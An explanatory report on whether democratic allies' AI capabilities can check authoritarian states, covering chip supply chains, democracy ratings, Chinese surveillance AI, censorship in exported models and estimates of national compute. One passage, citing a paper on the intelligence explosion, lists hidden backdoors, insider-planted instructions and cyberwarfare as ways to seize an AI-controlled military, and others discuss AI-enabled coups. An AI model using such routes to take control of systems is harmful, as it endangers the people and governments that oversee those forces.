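# Democratic allies' AI capabilities and the balance with authoritarian states

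## Democratic allies, authoritarian states and AI power

Artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming a source of military, economic and political power, and the United States and China hold most of the means to build it. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about whether the AI capabilities of democratic allies can stop authoritarian states, above all China, a one-party state, from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The term "democratic allies" covers the United States and the democracies tied to it by alliance or close partnership. Many of those partner democracies, such as Japan, South Korea and Germany, are middle powers, which are states other than the United States and China with real economic or technical weight.

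### Two kinds of concentrated power

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading US AI company Anthropic, argued that AI could concentrate power both within states and among them. Within a state, a ruler or small group could escape everyone else's control. Autocrats today depend on people to carry out orders, he wrote, and people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. Autonomous weapons and AI that reads a whole country's communications would remove that limit. Among states, one country or bloc could grow strong enough to dictate to the rest, since a state whose military alone commanded the most powerful AI could outsmart every other state. In the extreme case, it would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others.

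Preventing any one state from dominating the others does not prevent a government from concentrating power at home. If the democratic allies and China had equally capable AI, neither side would hold a decisive strategic advantage, but the Chinese government could still use its AI against its own population. Amodei also warned of this outcome, and compared it to the rival blocs of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A democratic coalition strong enough to contain every autocracy would also be a concentration of power among states. Because the United States supplies most of the coalition's strength, much would depend on who holds power in Washington and under what checks.

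### Compute, training and models

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers train the model by feeding it vast amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its outputs. Training a model and then running it to produce outputs both use compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. Training a large model is a single project that takes a great deal of compute, while the compute needed to run it grows with the number of people and programs using it. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the US company Nvidia. A chip that does twice the work of an H100 in the same time counts as two H100-equivalents.

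A frontier model is among the most capable available at the time. Many developers keep the parameters of such models secret and sell access over the internet, so they or their government can cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters instead. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and change the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

Some states host large data centres, often for foreign companies, but have no company that produces frontier models. Such a state could run many copies of an existing model, as Amodei pointed out, and still be unable to develop a more advanced one.

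### From chip design to data centre

No country controls every stage of making an AI chip. US companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom do most of the design, using specialised software to lay out the circuits. The Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that factories use to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Japanese firms are major suppliers of the silicon wafers and of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that take the pattern, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

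An AI chip combines three components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026): logic, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the logic, which does the calculations. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory, which stores data and feeds it to the logic at high speed. TSMC then does the advanced packaging, setting logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Other firms build the packaged chips into boards and server racks. That stage is hard to trace, but it takes place in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). The chain ends with the hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large cloud data centres. Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of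 AI* that five of them, all American, hold 71% of the world's AI compute.

How soon a crisis would reduce chip deliveries depends on which production step it halts. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the logic roughly 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages it roughly 8 weeks before. A halt in fabrication alone would therefore reach customers after about four months, and a halt in packaging after about two. The tightest limit on production has also shifted from packaging in Taiwan, which held back output in late 2024 and early 2025, to memory, which is mostly a South Korean business. Epoch AI reports that the memory shortage should last through 2027.

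The table shows who leads each stage. The national shares from the trade publication Evertiq (2025) cover the whole chip industry, while the figures from Epoch AI and from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cover the steps and materials that AI hardware needs.

| Stage | Leader | Size of the lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | 51% of the world total | Evertiq |
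| Design software and reusable circuit designs | United States | 68% | Evertiq |
| Chip-making equipment, all types | United States | 47%, ahead of Japan (26%) and the EU (18%) | Evertiq |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands | 100%, all ASML | Akimitsu |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan | about 90%, TSMC | Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | two of the three suppliers; the largest has about 57% | Akimitsu |
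| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | about 90%, TSMC | Akimitsu |
| Data centres | United States | 72% of AI compute since 2022, against about 10% for China | Epoch AI |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China | about 99% of primary output | Akimitsu |

Akimitsu, an economist, compares the concentration of these stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's market share as a fraction, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, based on a single supplier with 90% of the market (0.9 × 0.9 × 10,000). US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, so memory, at 4,174, is as concentrated as a market with about 2.4 equal-sized suppliers.

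Many companies compete to produce frontier models, but nearly all of them answer to the US or Chinese government. On the same index, production scored only about 490 in 2025 when counted by company, equivalent to about twenty equal developers. Counted by country, it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, equivalent to fewer than two equal countries. The direction is clear, although the 2026 figure rests on only 23 models.

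The democratic allies, including the United States, lead every stage in the table except gallium. Without the United States, they still lead in lithography, fabrication, memory and packaging, but not in design, software or data centres. The United States also needs its allies, since it has 10% of the world's wafer fabrication and 3% of its assembly, testing and packaging, according to Evertiq. A country that leads a stage does not always control it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that US export controls, which require a licence to sell listed goods, software or services abroad, cover some equipment that other countries make with American technology.

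China is strongest at the start of the supply chain, where minerals are processed. It processes 90% of the world's rare earths and 93% of its graphite, and produces nearly all its gallium. Each is a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Akimitsu shows why a mineral's price is a poor guide to this risk. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by about 0.1%, but without gallium the manufacturer could not make the chip. China required export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu also finds that the supply of such minerals is concentrated because of where companies built refineries, and much less because of geology, so other countries could reduce the concentration by building their own.

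### Who counts as a democratic ally

A country counts as a democratic ally if it is a democracy and has a defence treaty or a close security or technology partnership with the United States. Two annual ratings provide a common standard for judging whether a country is a democracy.

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, use data from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 experts. They sort countries into four types:

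- A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive.
- An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough freedom of expression, freedom of association or electoral fairness.
- An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections and respects those freedoms to a satisfactory degree.
- A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and it protects civil liberties and equality before the law.

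Freedom House, a US non-profit, scores each country's political rights out of 40 and civil liberties out of 60 in *Countries and Territories*, then labels the country Free, Partly Free or Not Free. A workable rule is to count a country as democratic only if V-Dem rates it an electoral or liberal democracy and Freedom House rates it Free.

| Country | V-Dem type, end of 2025 | Freedom House, 2026 | Passes the democracy test? |
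|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Liberal democracy | 97, Free | Yes |
| Japan | Liberal democracy | 96, Free | Yes |
| Taiwan | Liberal democracy | 93, Free | Yes |
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | 83, Free | Yes |
| United States | Electoral democracy | 81, Free | Yes |
| Israel | Electoral democracy | 73, Free | Yes |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | 65, Partly Free | No |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 62, Partly Free | No |
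| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 48, Partly Free | No |
| Qatar | Closed autocracy | 25, Not Free | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 18, Not Free | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free | No |
| China | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free | No |

The four partners that hold the critical stages of chip-making all comfortably qualify as democracies. The United States also qualifies, but by a smaller margin than it once did. In 2025 it lost V-Dem's liberal-democracy status for the first time in over 50 years, and Nord and colleagues describe power rapidly concentrating in the presidency. Their measure of legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third that year, while the electoral parts of the index held steady. The country's Freedom House score fell by 3 points, to its lowest since the organization began publishing 0–100 scores in 2002, bringing the net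 loss since 2005 to 12 points (Freedom House, 2026). Given V-Dem's margin of error, the United States may still be a liberal democracy, and neither organization rates it close to an autocracy. But the decline is in the checks against concentrated power within the state, and the United States has most of the world's AI compute, so there is good reason to measure the allies' strength both with and without it.

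Excluding India is the choice most open to dispute. Freedom House gives India 31 points for political rights, only one fewer than the United States, but 31 for civil liberties, compared with 49 for the United States. Someone who considers only whether voters can remove their government might include India. Civil liberties deserve more weight in a judgement about AI, because AI could make surveillance and censorship much cheaper.

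Israel passes, although V-Dem moved it out of the top class in 2023. Its ratings do not cover the Palestinian territories, which Freedom House scores separately at 22 for the West Bank and 2 for the Gaza Strip. Hungary fails on both ratings despite belonging to NATO and the European Union, but the ratings describe 2025, so its status needs checking against later events. Singapore, a close security partner of the United States, also fails on both. V-Dem marks 21 countries as too close to the line between democracy and autocracy to place with confidence, but Hungary, India and Singapore are not among them, so measurement error does not explain their exclusion.

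The Gulf monarchies are non-democratic partners, and some such partners host large data centres. A host government could in principle seize a data centre and use the AI inside it. A data centre in the Gulf may therefore add to the compute that American companies own without adding to the compute safely under democratic control. Amodei ranks the danger of such a seizure below the danger from China, which develops its own frontier models.

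### From the "entente" to the middle powers

The best-known case for pooling the AI strength of democracies is Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since better propaganda and surveillance help autocrats. He proposed an "entente strategy", a name he credited to a paper then forthcoming from the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, expand quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that backed it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would do better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing. The lead might be temporary at first, but Amodei hoped the coalition could turn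 it into an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Cold War ended.

Amodei has a stake in this because his company, Anthropic, builds frontier models and supplies them to US defence and intelligence agencies. He has also listed AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to gain power. The idea spread well beyond Anthropic. The physicist Max Tegmark described it as gaining support in national-security, AI-safety and technology circles in the United States and allied countries.

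The full entente proposal assumes that AI will be powerful enough to give the allies a decisive advantage and that they will be able to control it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) helps to separate these assumptions. It places the proposal within a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build AI far beyond human ability gains a decisive strategic advantage. One group of critics expects humans to lose control of such AI, so winning the race would gain the winner nothing. Another group expects AI to replace much human work but never to let one state overwhelm the others. A more modest version of the proposal withstands this second criticism, because even if AI only adds to ordinary economic and military strength, the allies still have reason to want more of it than China has.

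By 2026 part of the debate had moved from how democracies could stay ahead of China to how they should deal with one another. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States needs a coalition to match the scale China gets from its protected home market and vast production capacity. But Brookings warns that dependence on American AI, as much as on Chinese AI, could leave middle powers formally sovereign while others control the systems they run on. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Because the company could not verify nationality in real time, it suspended the models for every user until the government lifted the controls.

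Middle powers cannot spend enough to end their dependence on foreign AI. Private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, and no group of middle powers could come close to that. Brookings recommends that they aim, more modestly, for enough capacity of their own and enough freedom to switch suppliers to keep any single dependence from turning into subordination. It advises them to work inside Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on AI supply chains, where interests coincide, and to build separate capabilities alongside it in areas such as models, data and procurement.

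## Which authoritarian uses of AI outside strength can check

An authoritarian government can use AI to control its own population, to gain influence in other countries, and to strengthen its armed forces and hackers. In general, outsiders have more chances to obstruct a use of AI the further it extends beyond the government's borders. Allied forces can deter or defeat an attack, and allied companies can compete for customers abroad, but neither does much to protect citizens whose own police use AI against them.

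### How AI could free rulers from the people they depend on

Amodei points out that autocrats need people to carry out their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds two further limits on a ruler. A government that badly mistreats its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, risks a coup or a revolt that the forces allow to succeed. And a state that depends on taxes needs a productive population. The paper compares a heavily automated state to "rentier states", which depend on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens.

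To remove these limits, AI would have to take over surveillance, enforcement and much of production. Surveillance is the easiest to automate. *Tyranny of City Brain* (2024) cites a Chinese magazine article that likened 50,000 surveillance cameras to 50,000 sleepless police officers, and notes that cameras are little use unless someone monitors the footage. Facial recognition software now does much of that monitoring.

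Enforcement would require machines that can use force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who suppresses uprisings with an army and police force of drones and robots designed to be totally loyal. If AI could also do most jobs, strikes would no longer be effective. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, adds that a ruler could then replace even the supporters who had helped him take power. Forethought, which sees the same danger in democracies, wrote in April 2025 that this would take AI far more capable than any available at the time.

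*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. It argues that autonomous AI systems will act in ways a regime can neither foresee nor punish, and that automation will leave many citizens redundant and disaffected. Mass unemployment would threaten a ruler only if the unemployed could still organise or win over soldiers, and automated surveillance and enforcement would make both harder. Unreliable AI is the more serious problem for a ruler, because one who cannot predict what autonomous weapons will do has reason to keep human soldiers, who can refuse orders.

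### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) carried out the most detailed test of AI as a tool of control in *AI-tocracy*. They studied Chinese prefectures, the level of local government below the province. They drew 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database built from news reports. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts and identified 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies.

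The economists first asked whether unrest led the police to buy more. Comparing each prefecture with itself over time, they found that a rise of one standard deviation in unrest (a standard unit of how much a quantity varies) preceded a rise of about 0.20 standard deviations in purchases the next quarter. Something else, such as a local economic boom, might have caused both, so they used the weather as a source of chance variation. When unrest is breaking out around the country, thunder or rain affects whether it breaks out in a given city, but has no obvious direct effect on police purchasing. Unrest predicted from the weather had a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

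It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore checked whether the same weather produced less unrest in places that already had more facial recognition. In places with an average stock, a rise of one standard deviation in weather favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the increase was 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools had no such effect, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments.

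The estimate of one quarter is less certain than the finding about purchases. In the baseline calculation, chance alone would produce a result that large between 5% and 10% of the time, although the evidence is stronger when the calculation accounts for population. Unrest was also very uneven across prefectures, with an average of 2.4 events per three-month period and a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few places with many events probably have a large effect on the result.

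The study also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and that a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI was therefore replacing some enforcers, as the argument about rulers predicts, but it was also creating work for people who analyse what the software finds.

The purchases also strengthened the industry. Within two years of a first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products (a 49% increase), and its likelihood of exporting had tripled. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, but they do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

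### Later evidence and its limits

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, extends this work with much larger data. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total, though they reduced protest within about 200 metres and may have pushed some of it a few streets away. The paper's explanation is that cameras make people nearby cautious, while facial recognition lets police identify organisers and stop them before a protest grows. The city-level result is an association, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the weather test, but both studies find that cameras achieve little without software to identify people.

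In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI has made the Chinese state decisively stronger. They note that recorded protests kept rising as surveillance spread, and that the 2022 movement against COVID lockdowns grew across the country despite heavy censorship. They add that the party's control still rests on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police. According to AsiaNews (2026), an official in Shaanxi province admitted that petitioners, who take their complaints to higher authorities, are now outnumbered by the people sent to monitor and block them.

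Protest totals are a poor test of whether surveillance works. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor recorded over 5,000 protests in 2025, and the count for the first 11 months was 48% higher than a year earlier, according to Tibetan Review. That increase is consistent with the finding of *AI-tocracy*, because facial recognition could prevent some protests while a weak economy caused many more. Freedom House found that wage protests rose 60% in the months before the 2026 Lunar New Year and linked the rise to firms that could not pay their workers.

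A fall in the count can mislead just as easily. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 protests between April and June 2026, 45% fewer than the roughly 1,540 implied for the same months of 2025. But a new censorship campaign had begun in February, and Freedom House's preliminary estimate is that it halved the number of protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. If the campaign also halved the share of protests that the Monitor could record, the same amount of protest as in 2025 would have produced about 770 records, so protest may not have fallen at all.

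Together, these studies support a limited version of the argument. Facial recognition makes Chinese police more effective and saves some labour, but none of the studies shows a ruler who can do without police, officials or workers. The studies also mostly concern facial recognition, and the AI systems of 2026 can do far more than identify faces.

### What allies can do about control at home

More capable AI in the United States or Japan does not directly protect a protester in China. Military deterrence works by threatening to respond to an attack, and governments do not usually threaten war over how another state polices its citizens. Better allied models do not reach many Chinese users either, because the state blocks foreign content and filters what people post.

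Allies could instead deny a regime some of the chips it needs. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for this because, it says, frontier AI would make China's existing surveillance cheaper, more pervasive and more sophisticated. Restrictions might delay this, but they come too late to keep facial recognition from Chinese police, who bought large quantities of it from Chinese companies during the 2010s. Those companies used police contracts and data to improve their products, so losing foreign customers would not stop the cycle that *AI-tocracy* describes.

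An automated security force would have a new weakness, because outsiders might be able to hack it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists cyberwarfare, hidden backdoors and instructions planted by insiders among the ways someone could take over an AI-controlled military. Allies with better cyber tools could in principle exploit this weakness against a repressive regime. But sabotaging the security forces of a nuclear-armed state could start a war, so allies could hardly rely on it as a routine check.

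### Selling surveillance abroad

Outsiders have more influence when the technology is sold abroad, because the buyer can choose another supplier. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

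China and the United States have similar totals, but their customers differ. The economists compared each country's surveillance exports with its exports of other advanced technologies, such as robotics, to account for some pairs of countries trading more than others. On that comparison, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. For the United States, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did trade in other advanced technologies.

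These figures count announcements, so a small contract counts as much as a large one. American companies might also not announce sales to autocracies, but the comparison between China and the rest of the world barely changed when the economists left out American sales. A deal does not prove repression, since police can use the same system to look for ordinary criminals.

Winning these customers from China would not be enough to stop the spread of surveillance. Among the 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 purchases: 2.2 from China, 0.8 from the United States and 5.5 from elsewhere. If China had sold nothing and no other supplier had replaced it, about three-quarters of the purchases would have remained. Democracies are among the suppliers, and the data include a German sale of security equipment for a bridge linking Hong Kong and Macau to mainland China.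 Allied strength therefore limits this trade only if the allies also restrict what their own companies sell.

The effect may be greatest in partly democratic countries. Carrozza and colleagues point out that China built its system over decades on top of an existing human network, whereas a government without one can now buy many of the parts ready-made. They name the governments of Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among those interested. Once officials have connected facial recognition to a national identity database, a later government may struggle to remove it, so an alternative supplier helps most before the first purchase.

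### Censorship in exported models

Chinese chatbots and open-weight models can also carry political influence by repeating the party's positions in their answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measures this. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as US models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025). The underlying rates were fairly low. DeepSeek V3.1 matched such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the US models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

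NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a later test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found an even larger gap between languages. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and showed minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. NIST had expanded its question set, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek.

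*Controlling information in the age of AI* reached a different conclusion. Its testers put over 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots and got almost the same refusals and official-sounding answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The two tests covered different products and scored answers differently. NIST measured agreement with particular talking points, so a refusal might barely affect its score but would stand out in the other test. Until someone runs both tests on the same models, it is unsafe to assume that foreign users escape the censorship. NIST's July 2026 assessment of a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, has no section on censorship.

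Allies can reduce this influence by offering models that people abroad prefer. NIST works under a US policy of promoting American AI, and the commerce secretary used the DeepSeek results to warn against relying on foreign models. Price and availability also matter to users, and downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Skilled users can also try to train the censorship out of an open-weight model. Neither remedy helps people in China, where the measured censorship is heaviest and the government decides which models they may use.

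### Military and cyber power

Anthropic says the Chinese military is buying AI systems that Chinese companies developed for commercial use, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and supporting cyberattacks. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, so it has an interest in stressing the danger. The purchases are also better evidence of what the military wants than of how well the systems would work in combat.

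The claim is plausible because any army can download a capable open-weight model. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, had cyber abilities similar to those of a US model released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. An allied company's refusal to serve the Chinese military has no effect on what that military does with a model it runs itself.

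Allied AI can directly counter the use of AI in military and cyber attacks. If allied forces have AI as good as an attacker's or better, the attacker has less reason to expect a quick victory. In cyber conflict, defenders can use the same AI capabilities as attackers to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, using its Claude Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. Each fix helps protect everyone who installs it, whichever country an attack comes from.

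The allies' AI capabilities can serve as a counterweight only if the allies put them into use in time. Anthropic expects a government to be able to field a new AI capability within weeks, so a better model in an allied laboratory would not help an ally whose forces took years to adopt it. A very large lead could also be dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that if the United States were about to gain an overwhelming military advantage, China might use force to prevent it.

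In the table, a direct check means that allied AI counters the use itself. An indirect check affects supplies or the choices of third countries. Military parity would directly check attacks but would not affect the uses in the first two rows.

| Authoritarian use of AI | Checked by allied AI strength? | How, and where the check stops |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and tracking citizens at home | Not at all | Chinese companies already supply the technology to Chinese police |
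| Censoring speech at home | Not at all | The state controls which foreign services its citizens can reach |
| Replacing soldiers, police and officials | Indirectly | Chip restrictions may delay it; hacking such a force would risk war |
| Selling surveillance systems abroad | Indirectly | Buyers can choose other suppliers, but those suppliers may also sell tools of repression |
| Spreading censored models abroad | Indirectly | Better allied models can win users, but not where a government blocks them |
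| Cyberattacks on other countries | Directly | Defenders can repair weaknesses first, if users install the repairs |
| AI-enabled military attack | Directly | Comparable forces can deter or defeat it, if the allies field them in time |

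## Measuring each side's computing power

Allied AI can deter an attack or win customers abroad only if the allies have enough compute to train good models and run them at scale. Public data on AI chips are fragmented, so researchers estimate each country's compute indirectly, by listing known data centres, tracing chips to the companies that bought them, or following shipments through customs records. By all three methods, the United States has more than 70% of the world's AI compute, while China has about 5% to 15%, depending on the method and the date.

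### Location, ownership and control

A chip may be in one country, belong to a company from another and be subject to the laws of both. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) found such mismatches throughout the AI supply chain. They linked companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but production on Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam had the reverse pattern, with one position for companies headquartered there and four for production on its territory. They note that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its production is enough to establish that a government has control.

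If an American cloud company builds a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese AI developer, the compute counts as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Legal control is divided, because Malaysia can send police to the building and the United States can give orders to the company.

According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips outside China, subject to checks on how they use the chips and whether they are under sanctions. Chinese developers can therefore use more compute than China contains.

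Within the United States, too, companies don't always own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes those chips to the cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate dataset with estimates of how much compute each developer uses.

Most of these estimates use H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI works out from the highest number of 8-bit calculations a chip can perform per second. By that measure, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method but cautions that calculation speed does not fully measure a chip's performance. A chip with slow memory or poor connections to other chips spends more time waiting for data, so two countries with the same total could get different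 amounts of work from their chips.

### Listing known clusters

A cluster is a group of AI chips connected to work together on one task. On Epoch AI's list for May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, long leaders in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares. A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG that draws on data from Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve, shows the same figures for the United States and China and a share below 5% for the European Union.

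A list omits any cluster that researchers have not found. This weakness matters most for China, which discloses little about its computing infrastructure. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

Lists of very large sites also leave out most of the world's compute. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI had identified more than 60 such sites, finished or under construction, by July 2026. Together they represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the compute deployed worldwide. Only three of the sites were in China.

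A list can also overstate a country's compute if it treats announced projects as working data centres. A ranking on the data site Voronoi gives the United Arab Emirates more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. For that to be true, each chip would have to do the work of more than 120 H100s, about fifty times what a TPUv7 can do. The Emirates' total would also rival the world's entire stock, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million in January 2026. The ranking probably includes sites that exist only as plans. Dividing the claimed compute by the chip count can quickly reveal this kind of error.

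### Tracing chip sales to owners

Counting chip sales avoids the need to find each data centre. For Nvidia, the largest supplier, Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips sold from the company's quarterly revenue from them and their estimated prices. It then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. It also uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports to help estimate how many chips went to each buyer.

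Using this method, Epoch AI found that the share of the world's AI compute owned by the five big American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Total American ownership is higher, because these figures leave out companies such as xAI and the cloud provider CoreWeave. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

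These figures do not show where the chips are, and American hyperscalers often build data centers abroad. They also slightly overstate the compute in operation, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips can take weeks or months to start work after that. Some chips have joint owners, and a significant minority belong to buyers that Epoch AI groups as "Other". That group probably includes most of the compute that allied governments and companies own, so the ownership data provide little information about individual allies.

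### Following chips through customs

Raw customs figures are a misleading guide to where AI chips are located. In 2023 Hong Kong was the largest importer of processors, with 20% of the world total, while the United States had less than 5%, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*. But Hong Kong re-exports many of its imports. Many chips bound for American data centres first go to factories elsewhere, which build them into servers, so they enter the United States under a different customs category. The categories are also too broad to separate AI chips from the processors in ordinary computers, as World Trade Atlas points out.

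Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate combines customs records with data on domestic production. It relies on nearly all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan, which gives researchers a common starting point for tracing them. The resulting shares of compute since 2022 are 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American lead was still growing, as the United States received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the estimate (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

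According to the same report, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but about 10% of the compute, so the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Epoch AI attributes the gap to export controls and to China's reliance on less powerful chips. Counting chips without adjusting for their speed would therefore considerably overstate China's computing power.

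Many of the AI chips sold in China are still American. Nvidia had 34% of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). How far Huawei can replace foreign suppliers depends on how many chips it can make in future, which export controls also limit.

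### Why the estimates differ

| Method | Period | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Owners of chips sold | End of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5%, without smuggled chips | up to about 24%, including smaller American owners |
| Customs and domestic production | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

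China's share is higher on the cluster list than in the customs estimate, even though the list probably misses Chinese sites. Part of the explanation is that the list is older. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If growth is steady, the running total grows at the same rate, so the total a year ago was 40% of today's. The cluster list, from May 2025, therefore predates more than half of the compute in the later estimate.

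The Chinese figures are consistent if China's share of new chips fell. If China had 15% of the older compute, which makes up 40% of the later total, that would contribute 6 percentage points (0.40 × 15). To reach 10% overall, China would need another 4 points from the newer compute, or about 7% of it (4 ÷ 0.60). Such a fall is plausible because the US tightened its controls in 2025 and China restricted purchases of an Nvidia chip designed to comply with them.

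Timing explains the American figures less well. For the American share to fall from 75% of the older compute to 72% of the later total, the United States must have received about 70% of the newer compute, but it received 78% in the first half of 2026. The cluster list therefore probably overstated the American share. Large, well-publicised sites are mostly American, and a list of them can easily omit chips spread among smaller data centres in other countries. Customs records are more likely to include those chips, which would help explain why everyone else has 18% in the customs estimate and only about 10% on the list.

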